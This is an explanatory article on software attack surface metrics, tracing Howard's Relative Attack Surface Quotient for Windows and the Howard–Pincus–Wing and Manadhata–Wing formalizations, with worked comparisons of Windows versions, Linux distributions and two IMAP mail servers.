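# The attack surface metric: Howard's Relative Attack Surface Quotient and the Manadhata–Wing formalization

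## What problem was Howard trying to solve, and how did he measure Windows?

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of ways in which an attacker can enter the system and potentially cause damage. An attack surface metric turns that set into a number, so engineers can tell whether a new version of a program gives attackers more or fewer openings than the old one. Michael Howard, a security program manager at Microsoft, proposed such a metric for Windows in February 2003, in a column for developers titled *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*. He listed the features of Windows that attackers tend to use, gave each a weight, and calculated a weighted total for each of seven Windows configurations. This total became known as the Relative Attack Surface Quotient, or RASQ.

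That same year, Howard, Jon Pincus of Microsoft Research and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University restated the calculation in formal terms in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. Wing and her student Pratyusa Manadhata then replaced Howard's hand-made list with a general method, which they published in full in 2011. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now defines *attack surface* in its glossary as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

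### The product groups' question

Howard's problem came out of Trustworthy Computing, a campaign that Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, began in January 2002 by challenging all 50,000 employees to build more trustworthy products. Microsoft (2003) described the campaign ten days before the release of Windows Server 2003, the first operating system the campaign produced. The company had ordered more than 11,000 Windows engineers to stop development and spend 10 weeks on security training, testing and analysis.

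The product groups working with Howard's team wanted to know how much more secure such effort had made the version in development than the version on sale. Howard asked a number of security academics and concluded that the industry did not even know how to define the answer.

Howard and colleagues objected to the obvious way of measuring security, which is to count vulnerabilities. A vulnerability, in line with NIST's *vulnerability* entry, is a weakness in a system or its controls that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or technique that does so. A count of bugs found or fixed in the code misses undiscovered bugs, and it treats a hard-to-reach nuisance the same as a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole machine. A count of public security advisories ignores how the owner configured the machine, including whether the faulty feature was even on. A version still in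 development also has no public record to count.

A record of past attacks is no better a guide, because a weak product that no one has attacked can look safer than a strong one that a very skilled attacker once broke. Howard made this point in his patent *Determining Relative Attack Surface*, which he applied for on 30 June 2003 and the US patent office granted to Microsoft in November 2007.

Even where a record exists, the totals depend on the scoring rules. Microsoft faced this problem when it compared the security bulletins for Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 over the first 292 days after each release. It had rated the older bulletins on a three-level severity scale and the newer ones on a four-level scale. Microsoft explained to critics in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that staff had re-rated the old bulletins on the new scale before comparing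 the two sets.

### Off by default

Howard's alternative was to count parts of Windows, and following it takes a little vocabulary.

- A service is a program that runs in the background without a user interface. Microsoft's *Services* page gives web serving, file serving and printing as examples.
- A socket is an endpoint through which a program exchanges data over a network. It is open when at least one service is listening on it.
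- Privilege is the level of control with which a piece of code runs. The most powerful account for services on Windows is SYSTEM, also called LocalSystem, which is roughly what root is on Unix. Most services do not need that much power, according to Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account* documentation, yet Microsoft's *User Rights* page records that Windows 2000 ran its own system services under the account automatically.
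- An access control list (ACL) is a list attached to an object such as a file. Each entry, as Microsoft's *Access control lists* page puts it, names a user or group and the access to allow or deny them. Howard's "weak" ACLs are those that give everybody full control.

In the column, Howard wrote that really nasty security problems arise when a product has a flaw and is either popular or running by default. He took flaws as a given, because attackers will invent methods nobody has thought of yet and programmers make mistakes. He reprinted an email exchange from December 2002 in which a colleague argued that safe code need not check its input. The few lines of code the colleague offered as proof had the wrong size for the memory buffer.

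The vendor controls the second condition. Howard argued that attackers cannot attack a vulnerable feature that is not running, but will attack one that runs by default, whether or not anyone uses it, because so many machines expose it. He presented switching features off as a second line of defence behind code review and testing.

Recent events supported his argument. Windows 2000 shipped with Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), enabled. Howard and two colleagues recalled that many people whose machines caught the Code Red and Nimda worms, including one of the three, did not know they were running a web server. The argument holds only as long as the owner leaves the feature off, so it applies to the machine as delivered.

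It also gave Howard something he could measure, which he called "attackability," meaning how exposed a product is to attack rather than how many flaws it contains. He wrote that banks will always attract robbers, but that does not mean every bank has a weakness that lets them succeed. Exposure can be measured without knowing where the flaws are, just as one can count a bank's doors and windows without knowing which locks are faulty.

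### The calculation

The method has three steps. The analyst first goes through a product's old vulnerabilities to find its attack vectors, meaning the types of feature that attackers have often used. Each vector then gets a weight between 0.1 for a low threat and 1.0 for a severe one. Finally the analyst counts how many instances of each vector a running system has, multiplies each count by its weight, and adds up the products:

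RASQ = (weight₁ × count₁) + (weight₂ × count₂) + … + (weight₁₇ × count₁₇)

Howard's patent includes a worked example, which the column lacks. Its sample system has 16 open sockets with a weight of 1, which contribute 16 points, and 18 endpoints for remote procedure calls with a weight of 0.9, which contribute 16.2. The 39 named pipes, 63 services and remaining items are multiplied by their weights in the same way. The calculation involves no division, so "quotient" is a misnomer. The word appears in the patent and in Howard's paper with Pincus and Wing, while the column uses only "relative attack surface".

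For Windows, Howard arrived at 17 vectors. They fall into five kinds, explained here with the help of the definitions that Howard and colleagues supplied later:

- **Ways in from the network (four).** Open sockets; open remote procedure call (RPC) endpoints, which let a program on another machine call functions on this one; open named pipes, another channel between programs that remote machines can reach; and null sessions, which are anonymous remote connections to pipes and shared folders.
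- **Services (three).** Services installed and not disabled, services running by default, and services running as SYSTEM.
- **Parts of the web server (four).** Active web handlers, which deal with particular protocols; active ISAPI filters, which are add-ins that process requests; dynamic web pages, which run code on the server; and executable virtual directories, from which the server will run programs.
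- **Accounts (three).** Enabled accounts, enabled accounts in the administrators' group, and an enabled guest account.
- **Weak ACLs (three).** On files, on keys in the Registry (the Windows database of settings), and on shared folders.

The vectors overlap, so a service that starts by default and runs as SYSTEM counts under all three service vectors, and under a fourth if it opens a socket. This fits Howard's ranking of threats, in which such a service is a prime candidate for attack even if its code is very secure, while a weak ACL in the Registry ranks near the bottom. He did not publish the weights in the column; they appeared in his paper with Pincus and Wing, which also added three vectors.

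### Seven figures

Howard published results for seven configurations. The table ranks them from highest score to lowest and adds each score as a percentage of the Windows 2000 score.

| Configuration | Score | Share of the Windows 2000 score |
|---|---|---|
| NT 4 (Service Pack 6a) plus Option Pack | 597.9 | 171% |
| Windows 2000 | 348.9 | 100% |
| NT 4 (Service Pack 6a) | 316.9 | 91% |
| XP, firewall off | 189.5 | 54% |
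| Server 2003 plus IIS 6.0 | 188.8 | 54% |
| Server 2003 | 173.9 | 50% |
| XP, firewall on | 124.4 | 36% |

Howard pointed out that a default Windows Server 2003 machine scores half of what a default Windows 2000 machine does, 173.9 against 348.9. He also noted that installing the web server, IIS, adds only 14.9 points, or about 9%, on Windows Server 2003, while on Windows NT 4 the Option Pack used to install it added 281 points and nearly doubled the score.

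With the IIS web server running on both systems, Windows Server 2003 still scores 46% lower than Windows 2000. The halving in the first comparison therefore doesn't just reflect the fact that Windows 2000 came with IIS on and Windows Server 2003 came without it. Some of the 46% difference arises because the newer system's IIS 6.0 serves only static pages until an administrator enables more.

The rest came from many small changes. Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Delivers Higher Level of Security Without Compromising Functionality* (2003) announced that more than 20 services would be off by default or run with reduced privileges. Four months after the column, Howard (2003) described other changes in *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003*, for developers whose programs might break. Shared folders had given everyone full control but now gave everyone only read access,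 a direct response to Nimda, which had copied itself onto network shares. The top-level folder of the disk got a stricter ACL, and code running inside IIS moved from SYSTEM to a less privileged account.

Nearly all of these changes remove or downgrade something on the list of 17. A metric of this kind should behave that way, but this limits what the halving can prove, since Howard's group was helping the product teams shrink their attack surface and also drew up the list that scored them. The drop from 348.9 to 173.9 is good evidence that the Windows team carried out its plan, but the column has no data on whether attackers then broke into fewer machines.

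Turning on Windows XP's built-in firewall lowers its score by about a third, from 189.5 to 124.4, without changing the installed software. Howard does not comment on the difference, but it shows that the score depends on how the system is configured, so two owners of the same product can have quite different scores.

### Howard's caveats, and what others made of the number

Howard warned that the figure does not measure code quality, and that a high one does not mean the code has flaws. He said it is meaningful only when compared with the figure for a similar product, and that comparing different products is inaccurate. He likened it to cyclomatic complexity, an established measure of how many independent paths run through a program, which can also indicate trouble without locating it. He also warned that a vendor can cheat by routing many functions through one point that the metric counts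 once, which lowers the score even though an attacker can still reach every function. Howard hoped that software engineers were "beyond such silly games".

In the patent, Howard went further and proposed using the quotient to compare competing products, which is hard to reconcile with the warning in the column. He also described networks that would periodically recalculate each computer's score and restrict or shut down any machine whose score exceeded a set limit. An absolute limit makes sense only if the score is meaningful by itself. Patents are drafted to cover as many uses as possible, so the column is probably the better guide to which uses Howard thought the quotient could support.

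Microsoft's marketing was not so careful either. At the launch of Windows Server 2003 in April, chief executive Steve Ballmer said the product had 60% less attack surface area by default than Windows NT 4.0 Service Pack 3. Howard's column has no figure for Service Pack 3, but its figures for Service Pack 6a give a reduction of 45%, or 71% if the older system has the Option Pack. Coffee (2003), in *Lets Get Below the Surface of IT Measurements*, a column for the trade weekly eWeek, asked what the target was and which attacks the number covered. He doubted that "surface area" was a sensible metaphor when attackers choose where to strike. He also worried that a reassuring percentage might encourage customers to run servers without firewalls or trained administrators. Howard's list of vectors can at least partly answer the first complaint, but a bare percentage in a speech does not include that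 list.

### Using the count during development

In 2004 Howard turned the idea into practical advice for programmers in *Attack Surface*, an article in Microsoft's MSDN Magazine. His three goals were to run less code by default, let fewer untrusted users reach the code that does run, and limit the damage if someone exploits it.

For the first goal, he offered an 80/20 rule. If fewer than 80 percent of customers use a feature, developers should consider turning it off and make it easy to turn back on. His best example was PCT, an outdated encryption protocol. Microsoft issued a fix for a flaw in it in early 2004, and the faulty code was in both Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003. Windows Server 2003 was unaffected by default because its developers had disabled the protocol, but Windows 2000 web servers set up for encrypted connections had it on and needed the fix urgently.

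The second goal matters when customers need the feature. The Windows XP firewall, turned on by default in Service Pack 2, would have broken file and printer sharing in homes, so Microsoft opened the necessary ports to machines on the local network only. To illustrate the third goal, Howard cited a flaw in Crystal Reports, a reporting tool, that let attackers read and delete files. If the tool ran under the low-privilege account that Microsoft's ASP.NET web software uses by default, attackers could read files but not delete them. Howard chose these examples as an advocate of such measures, and he did not count the flaws that got past them. He did admit that the measures could cause problems, as when tightening Internet Explorer in Windows Server 2003 stopped Windows Update from working until the team made further changes.

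He also told teams to measure every week against a baseline taken early in the project. Engineers who know that someone is counting, he wrote, will try not to be the ones who raise the count. The same motive could also tempt them into the games he had dismissed a year before. His sample table shows changes over a month in the number of open TCP and UDP ports, which correspond to the two main ways of carrying data over the internet. The team has closed one of three TCP ports but opened a second UDP port. It has also added a third service and a new user account in the administrators' group. The table lists a question for the developers beside each increase, such as why the port is open by default, but it has no weights or total.

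## What did Howard, Pincus and Wing add to the Windows calculation?

Howard drew his 17 vectors from past vulnerabilities, but his column didn't define an attack or explain why these features should be added together. Howard, Pincus and Wing supplied definitions, published the weights and added three vectors in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They also compared the totals with users' experience of recent worms and listed more of the method's weaknesses than the column had.

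### A model of system and attacker

Howard, Pincus and Wing describe both the computer system and the attacker as state machines. A state machine is a mathematical description of something that changes step by step. It has a set of possible states, the states it can start in, a set of actions, and a rule for which states each action can lead to. Here, a state is a list of resources and their current values. Resources are either processes (running programs) or data, such as files.

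The two machines share some resources, such as a network connection, through which the attacker's actions can affect the system. The attacker's goal is a condition on the state, such as having root access to a particular machine.

To define a vulnerability, the authors compare the system as its designers intended it with the system as it actually is. They write Beh for a machine's behavior, the set of all sequences of states and actions it can go through:

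Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Vul therefore contains everything the actual system can do that the intended one cannot. The actual system might have a state it should not have, start in the wrong state, offer an extra action, or carry out a legitimate action wrongly, and any such difference is a vulnerability. The paper concentrates on actions that go wrong because their conditions are too weak. For example, a program that should reject long inputs might never check their length.

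An attack is a sequence of actions that reaches the attacker's goal and involves at least one vulnerability. Read strictly, this definition excludes an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses only functions that work as designed. The score is broader because it includes features such as enabled guest accounts, which can also work as designed.

### Three dimensions, and one flaw with two ways in

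Howard, Pincus and Wing give the attack surface three dimensions: targets and enablers, channels and protocols, and access rights. They chose the word "dimensions" only to suggest a surface, and they acknowledge that the three are not independent.

A target is a process or piece of data that the attacker aims to control, and an enabler is any other process or piece of data that the attack uses. The same browser can be a target in one attack and an enabler in another. The attacker reaches a target through channels. Some channels carry messages, such as sockets and named pipes, and others are shared storage, such as a file that one program writes and another reads. Protocols are the rules for exchanging information over a channel. Access rights determine what each user or process may do with each resource. More targets, more channels or broader access rights enlarge the attack surface.

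Howard, Pincus and Wing use Microsoft's security bulletin MS02-005, from February 2002, as an example. They work through the first of its six vulnerabilities, a buffer overrun in MSHTML, the component of Windows 2000 and Windows XP that displays web pages. A page can embed another object, and MSHTML did not check the object's length. If the object was longer than 512 bytes, MSHTML could run code hidden inside it, with the rights of whoever was using the machine.

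Internet Explorer and the email program Outlook Express both used MSHTML, so attackers had two ways to reach the flaw. In the browser attack, the victim requests a page from the attacker's server, and the browser passes it to MSHTML. In the email attack, the attacker sends the page as a message, the victim opens or previews it, and Outlook Express passes it to MSHTML. MSHTML is the target in both attacks, and the browser and Outlook Express are enablers, although Howard, Pincus and Wing note that people usually think of Outlook Express as the target.

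Both attacks also depend on the victim's settings. Windows sorts web content into security zones, and the victim must have allowed ActiveX controls, small programs that web pages can run, in the zone the page falls into. The email attack works only if mail does not go into the restricted zone. An administrator could block the email attack by putting mail in the restricted zone, or block both attacks by turning off ActiveX controls. Either change would leave the buffer overrun in the code, so the bug count would still be one.

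Howard and colleagues described a dozen bulletins in these terms to validate the model. This shows that their vocabulary fits real attacks, but it does not test the score, because the descriptions do not use it.

### From the model to a sum

In its general form, the measure is a function of everything in the three dimensions:

SURF = f(targets, enablers, channels, protocols, access rights)

The authors deliberately left f undefined. Analysts may want to measure different things on different systems, they argued, and a precise f can be extremely difficult to define even for one system. For Windows they used a version they themselves call very simplistic, which is Howard's weighted count sorted into four terms:

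SURF = channels + process targets + data targets + process enablers

Access rights have no term of their own and affect the result only through the weights.

| Term | Weight of each instance |
|---|---|
| Channels | Open socket 1.0; RPC endpoint 0.9; null session 0.9; named pipe 0.8 |
| Process targets | Service 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator; web handler 1.0; ISAPI filter 1.0; dynamic web page 0.6 |
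| Data targets | Account 0.7, plus 0.9 if it is in the administrators' group and 0.9 if it is the guest account; executable virtual directory 1.0; weak ACL on a shared folder 0.9, on a file 0.7, on a Registry key 0.4 |
| Process enablers | VBScript, JScript and ActiveX, 1.0 each for every application that runs them |

The three new vectors are the process enablers. Pincus and Wing added them after noticing that Howard had left out enablers such as scripting engines, which run code embedded in a page or message. Howard, Pincus and Wing checked only Internet Explorer and Outlook Express, so the new vectors can add at most six points.

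The regrouping also deals with the overlaps in Howard's list. Running by default and running as SYSTEM now add to a service's weight, and administrator or guest status adds to an account's weight. This reduces the original 17 vectors to 13 types.

For example, a service that is installed and not disabled scores 0.4. Running by default adds 0.8 and running as administrator adds 0.9, for a total of 2.1. One open socket raises this to 3.1. Moving the service to an ordinary account would lower the score to 2.2, and disabling it would lower the score to zero, assuming nothing else uses the socket.

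Howard and colleagues do not explain how they chose the individual weights, except to say that named pipes score slightly less because attackers generally can't reach them over the internet. The weights have a limited effect because in a plain sum many minor items can outweigh a serious one. Eight Registry keys with weak ACLs together score 3.2, slightly more than the administrator-level service with its open socket.

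### Checks against experience

Howard, Pincus and Wing argued that the totals matched what had happened to Windows users. The Code Red and Nimda worms were a far greater danger to Windows NT 4.0 machines with the IIS web server than to those without, and the machines with IIS score much higher. People generally considered Windows 2000 more secure than NT 4.0, and it scores lower when both run IIS. The three cite one trade-press article for that general opinion.

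The match with the worms is weak evidence. Four of the vectors are parts of the web server, so installing IIS would have raised the score even if no worm had ever exploited it.

Howard, Pincus and Wing also measured two systems locked down with Microsoft's security checklists for IIS. Lockdown reduced the score of NT 4.0 with IIS from 598.3 to 395.4 (34%) and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1 (11%). They called the decrease unsurprising, since the checklists tell administrators to disable services, remove unnecessary accounts and tighten ACLs, all of which reduce what the metric counts. They added that Code Red had not affected locked-down machines.

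At least for Code Red, the totals rank two machines in the wrong order, though Howard, Pincus and Wing do not say so. A locked-down NT 4.0 machine, which was safe from the worm, scores 395.4, while a default Windows 2000 machine, which was not safe, scores only 342.2.

Some totals also differ slightly from those in Howard's column, which gave 597.9 for NT 4.0 with IIS and 348.9 for Windows 2000. The added vectors can't explain the paper's lower figure for Windows 2000, because they can only add points. The paper doesn't explain the differences, but both are under 2% and neither changes the order of the versions.

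### What the total hides

Howard and colleagues advised readers to pay more attention to the count for each vector than to the total. They wrote that summing terms with different units does not "type check", meaning that it combines values of incompatible kinds. Machines with different weaknesses can also have the same total. A machine with ten open sockets and no executable virtual directories scores 10 points, as does one with ten such directories and no open sockets, but the two need quite different repairs.

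The method also ignores which service is using which socket, because it calculates the four terms separately. Suppose a machine runs two services by default, one as administrator (2.1 points) and one as an ordinary user (1.2 points), and has one open socket (1.0). The total is 4.3 whichever service is listening on the socket. The danger is greater if it is the administrator service, since an attacker who takes that over through the network gains far more control.

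All sockets count equally too, although Howard, Pincus and Wing thought that port 80, the usual port for web traffic and a well-known target, should count for more than others. Privilege raises the score of a service but not of other processes. An ISAPI filter scores 1.0 even under the weaker account that IIS 6.0 uses by default, so moving such code out of SYSTEM does not lower Windows Server 2003's score. The list also omits some openings, such as types of file that run automatically.

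A default score applies only until the owner turns features on, but Howard, Pincus and Wing granted that if 95% of machines stayed as delivered, one could say that users were more secure "in some global sense".

Howard had already warned in his column against comparing different products, and he, Pincus and Wing explained why in their paper. Windows and Linux have different attack vectors, and even with identical vectors they would face different threats. The three preferred to compare configurations of one system, vector by vector, so that a surprising count, such as too many accounts with administrator privileges, would lead engineers to re-examine the design decision behind it.

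### The Linux trial

The following year, in *Measuring a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2004) asked whether the method would work on Linux by itself. They redefined the attack surface as all the actions a system can perform and all the resources those actions involve, since any of them might play a part in a future attack. Listing all of these for Linux was impractical, so they turned to past attacks, as Howard had. They went through the CVE list, a public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and sorted the resources that appeared in it into 14 attack vectors, which they called attack classes.

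The 14 Linux vectors include some with no Windows equivalent, such as setuid root programs, which run with root's privileges no matter who starts them. In the paper version of *Measuring a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing could pair only ten of the Linux vectors with Windows ones. Four Linux vectors and ten Windows vectors had no counterpart, which supports the warning against comparing the two systems' scores.

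Their procedure called for a weight between 0 and 1 for each vector, based for example on how often it appeared in the CVE list. But in the trial they assigned no numerical weights and only counted instances. They also omitted three of the 14 vectors. Two concerned web servers, which they left off the test machines. The third was symbolic links, files that point to other files. Attackers can use these to make a vulnerable root program overwrite something important, but checking every root program for this vulnerability was impractical.

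The researchers measured Debian 3.0, a standard installation of Red Hat 9.0, a version of Red Hat that Carnegie Mellon's computing staff had customized, and a copy of that customized version that a graduate student had used for three months. The table leaves out two vectors on which all four systems had the same count.

| Vector | Debian | Red Hat, standard | Red Hat, customized | Red Hat, after use |
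|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sockets | 15 | 12 | 40 | 41 |
| Services running as root | 21 | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Services not running as root | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Setuid root programs | 54 | 54 | 72 | 72 |
| Enabled local accounts | 21 | 25 | 33 | 34 |
| Accounts with root's user or group ID | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Accounts without a password | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Files anyone can change | 7 | 7 | 21 | 37 |
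| Applications that run scripts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Standard Red Hat has the higher count on five vectors and Debian on one, with five ties, so Manadhata and Wing concluded that Red Hat was more exposed. This agreed with Debian's reputation as the more secure system, although they cited no evidence for that reputation. The comparison used no weights, so every vector counted equally. Debian does worse only on open sockets, to which Howard had given the maximum weight on Windows.

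Customization raised seven of the counts and lowered one, and the researchers judged that it had made Red Hat less secure. But the university's staff had also replaced several standard network services with versions that encrypted their traffic and used Kerberos, a system for authenticating users. People considered these versions safer, but the counts did not reflect this. Manadhata and Wing acknowledged the problem and proposed counting services with Kerberos separately, at a lower weight. The comparison over time is easier to interpret. Three months of ordinary use raised four counts and lowered none, and the number of files that anyone could change rose from 21 to 37.

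Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing admitted in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (2007) that there had been "no basis" for assigning weights, and described Howard's method as hard to replicate. Manadhata and Wing had observed in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2005) that neither the Windows nor the Linux study had a systematic way to identify attack vectors.

In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) identified two shortcomings of Howard's method from the trial. His ideas of an attack surface and an attack vector were informal, so analysts had no systematic way to find the vectors or weight them. The method also needed a security expert, as Howard was for Windows, at least to list the attack vectors and choose their weights, so most developers who might want to measure their own software could not use it.

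## How do Manadhata and Wing define and calculate an attack surface?

Howard's method starts from a list of features that attackers have used before. Manadhata and Wing start by asking where data can enter and leave the system, a question that applies to any program. An attacker exploits a buffer overrun by sending data into the system, while symbolic-link attacks, like those on Linux's root programs, exploit data that the system sends out. Both attacks use the system's methods (the functions in its code), its channels, and the data it shares with the outside. An analyst can look for these in the program itself, without a history of attacks on it.

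This starting point also limits what the method covers. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) restricts it to attacks in which someone sends data to the system or receives data from it. This excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products of a computation, such as the time it takes. The method counts technical damage, such as an attacker gaining root privilege, but not financial loss. It also leaves out the attacker's skill and equipment, so the attack surface is the same for a novice with a downloaded script as for a government agency. Like Howard in his column, Manadhata and Wing compare only similar systems, meaning versions of one product or products that do the same job.

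### The system and its environment

Manadhata and Wing, with Dilsun Kaynar, set out the formal model in 2007, and the 2011 version keeps its structure. They place the system in an environment made up of a user, a data store and all the other systems it interacts with. The user represents the attacker. The data store holds files, cookies and other items that several programs can share. For a web server, the other systems might include an application server and a directory server.

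Each of these is an input/output automaton, a state machine like the ones Howard, Pincus and Wing used, but with actions divided into three groups. Input actions receive data from outside, output actions send data out, and internal actions are invisible to other machines. The model joins one machine's output action to the input action of the same name in another. For example, when the attacker performs "send password", the server performs "send password" at the same moment and receives the data.

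The system's actions are the methods in its code. Each method has a precondition, which must hold before it can run, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards.

### What belongs to the attack surface

An entry point is a method that receives data from the environment. It is a direct entry point if the data come straight from outside. This happens when the attacker or another system calls the method with data, when the method reads from the data store, or when it calls another system and gets data back. A web server typically has all three kinds, in the functions that answer requests, read configuration files and query an application server.

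An indirect entry point receives outside data second-hand. Suppose a web server's login function passes the user's details to a function in the authentication module. The login function is a direct entry point and the authentication function an indirect one. Formally, an internal method m is an indirect entry point if there is an entry point m₁ and a data item d such that:

m₁.post ⇒ m.pre, and d appears in both m₁.post and m.pre

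In words, once m₁ has run, m can run, and both conditions involve the same data item. Since m₁ may itself be indirect, the definition covers data passed through any number of calls.

Exit points are defined like entry points, but for data leaving the system. A function that writes to a log file is a direct exit point, and a function that passes it the text to write is an indirect one.

A channel is a means of connecting to the system, such as the network socket on which a mail server listens for requests. An untrusted data item is persistent data that the system reads or writes directly and an attacker can also reach, such as a mail server's configuration file. The attacker can alter the file and wait for the server to read it. Data that exist only during one exchange, such as the text of a request, do not count separately because the attack surface already includes the methods that receive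 them.

The attack surface is a triple of sets, ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M contains the entry and exit points, C the channels and I the untrusted data items. All three sets depend on the environment, so two systems must be in the same environment for a fair comparison.

### What the two theorems prove

System A has a larger attack surface than system B if each of A's sets contains everything in B's matching set, and at least one of them contains something more:

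M_A ⊇ M_B, C_A ⊇ C_B and I_A ⊇ I_B, with at least one of the three strict (⊃)

A potential attack is any sequence of actions, performed by the system and its environment together, that includes at least one input or output action of the system. Manadhata and Wing prove in their first theorem that if A has the larger attack surface and everything else is equal, then:

attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B)

To prove this, suppose A has one method that B lacks. A can still do everything B can, so every potential attack on B is also one on A. The extra method exchanges data with the outside, directly or through other methods, so at least one sequence on A includes it, and B cannot perform that sequence.

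For an extra channel, the proof assumes that some method needs this channel and so cannot run on B. This is a simplification because a real server may offer the same functions on two ports. The second port would then enlarge the attack surface without necessarily adding a new sequence of actions.

The theorem also relies on a very broad definition of an attack. Howard, Pincus and Wing had required an attack to involve at least one vulnerability, but Manadhata and Wing require no flaw, harm or malice. Under their definition, a user reading their own email counts as a potential attack on the mail server. The theorem therefore shows that a system with more openings allows more interactions with the outside, but not whether any of the additional interactions are dangerous.

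The second theorem takes into account that some openings matter more than others. A resource's damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using it, and effort is the work of gaining the access rights it requires. More damage or less effort means a larger contribution. In the 2011 version, Manadhata and Wing give A a larger "attack surface measurement" than B in two cases. Either A has the larger attack surface and none of the shared resources contributes less in A, or the two surfaces are identical and at least one resource contributes more in A while the rest contribute the same. It follows that:

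attacks(A) ⊇ attacks(B)

The symbol has changed from ⊃ to ⊇, which allows the two sets to be equal. Manadhata and Wing write in their commentary that the number of potential attacks increases, but the proof shows only that none disappear, because a method with more privilege or looser access rights can replace the original in any sequence.

Both theorems apply only when one system's sets contain the other's, which is not true of many real pairs of systems. If a new release of a mail server drops one old command and adds ten, neither version's set of methods contains the other's, so the definitions do not rank them. The same is true of two mail servers that different teams wrote from scratch.

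### From sets to numbers

To rank resources and measure how far apart they are, Manadhata and Wing give each one a damage potential-effort ratio, its damage potential divided by its effort. They liken this to the attacker's benefit divided by the attacker's cost. The analyst estimates the ratio from six attributes, two for each kind of resource.

| Resource | Damage potential depends on | Effort depends on |
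|---|---|---|
| Method | The privilege it runs with | The access rights needed to call it |
| Channel | Its protocol | The access rights needed to connect |
| Data item | Its type | The access rights needed to read or write it |

Privilege matters because an attacker who takes over a method running as root gains root's powers. Protocols and data types matter because they restrict what an attacker can send. For example, an attacker can send raw bytes through a TCP socket but not an RPC endpoint, and can put executable code in a file but not in a Registry entry.

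The analyst ranks the possible values of each attribute and assigns numbers that reflect the ranking. If one privilege level would allow three times as much damage as another, its number should be three times as large. Manadhata and Wing say that developers with little security expertise can use their method, but they also describe the exact numbers as subjective and impossible to assign automatically. The analyst no longer has to list attack vectors, but still has to judge how much more damage an attacker could do with root access than with an ordinary account.

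The final measurement consists of three sums, where der is the ratio:

⟨ Σ der(m) over M, Σ der(c) over C, Σ der(d) over I ⟩

Keeping the sums apart avoids adding sockets to files, which Howard, Pincus and Wing had criticized in their own total.

The sums rank any two systems on each dimension, but the theorems do not support the ranking for every pair. Manadhata and Wing justify the sums informally: a method with a higher ratio can come before or after more other methods, so it can appear in more potential attacks. They do not prove that adding the ratios ranks systems correctly, and they give an example where it does not. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores 1,000, while a system with a single entry point whose ratio is 999 scores 999. Manadhata and Wing consider the first system intuitively more secure, despite its higher score. They respond that similar systems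 should not differ so drastically.

They also compare the sums to a standard calculation of risk, which multiplies the probability of each event by its consequence and adds up the results. The ratio represents the consequence, and the probability is the chance that the method has a flaw an attacker can exploit. Because such flaws are hard to predict, Manadhata and Wing assume every method has one and set every probability to 1. Elsewhere they treat the same ratio as a sign of how likely attackers are to use a resource, which would make it part of the probability instead.

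Manadhata and Wing call this assumption conservative. The value of 1 doesn't affect how two systems compare, because a probability of 0.01 for every method would shrink all totals a hundredfold and leave their order unchanged. But giving every method the same probability does affect the comparison, since a function that experts have tested for years counts as much as one written in a hurry if both have the same privilege and access rights.

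### Two mail servers

Manadhata and Wing published the full method in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in May 2011. One of its examples compares two open-source mail servers, Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 and Cyrus 2.2.10. Both support IMAP, a protocol for reading mail stored on a server, and each implements it in 33,000 to 34,000 lines of C code.

To find the resources, Manadhata and colleagues listed the standard C library functions that read or write data, and treated any method that calls one of them as a direct entry or exit point. Then they marked the places in the code where the program changes its privilege and where it checks the user's password. They used a software tool to produce a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. From it they could tell, for example, which methods run as root before the user has logged in. A method that can run under several combinations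 of privilege and access rights counts once for each combination.

Manadhata and Wing's scores are underestimates for two reasons. They found channels and files by watching default installations of the servers run, which can miss a file that the server opens only in unusual circumstances. They also had no tool that could trace data from one method to the next, so the 2011 figures leave out indirect entry and exit points. An authentication function that receives a stranger's password from another function could therefore be missing, even though a flaw in it might be serious.

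This table shows the calculation for methods, with the assigned numbers in brackets.

| Server | Privilege | Access rights | Direct entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root (5) | not logged in (1) | 45 | 5/1 | 225.00 |
| Courier | root (5) | logged in (3) | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | ordinary user (3) | logged in (3) | 141 | 3/3 | 141.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | not logged in (1) | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
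| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | anonymous (1) | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | logged in (3) | 33 | 4/3 | 44.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | administrator (4) | 35 | 4/4 | 35.00 |

Courier's total is 45×5/1 + 31×5/3 + 141×3/3 = 417.67, and Cyrus's is 343.00. More than half of Courier's score comes from the 45 entry and exit points that run as root and can be reached by an attacker without logging in. In these figures, Cyrus uses a special account called cyrus instead of root. This account ranks above an ordinary user because it can open everyone's mail. Courier has 62% more entry and exit points than Cyrus, but the weighting reduces the gap to 22%, mostly because so many of Courier's run with an ordinary user's privilege.

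The 2007 report gave higher totals, 522.00 for Courier and 383.60 for Cyrus, because it included some indirect entry points. The terms printed for Courier add up to 473.67, not 522.00. Courier scores higher than Cyrus with any of these figures.

The researchers gave every channel a damage potential of 1 because they could not rank the protocols. Both servers open an ordinary and an encrypted connection for reading mail, and anyone can reach these over the network. Both also open a local socket that requires a logged-in user (effort 4). Cyrus opens one more port, where users edit their mail-filtering rules. The totals are 1 + 1 + 1/4 = 2.25 for Courier and 3.25 for Cyrus.

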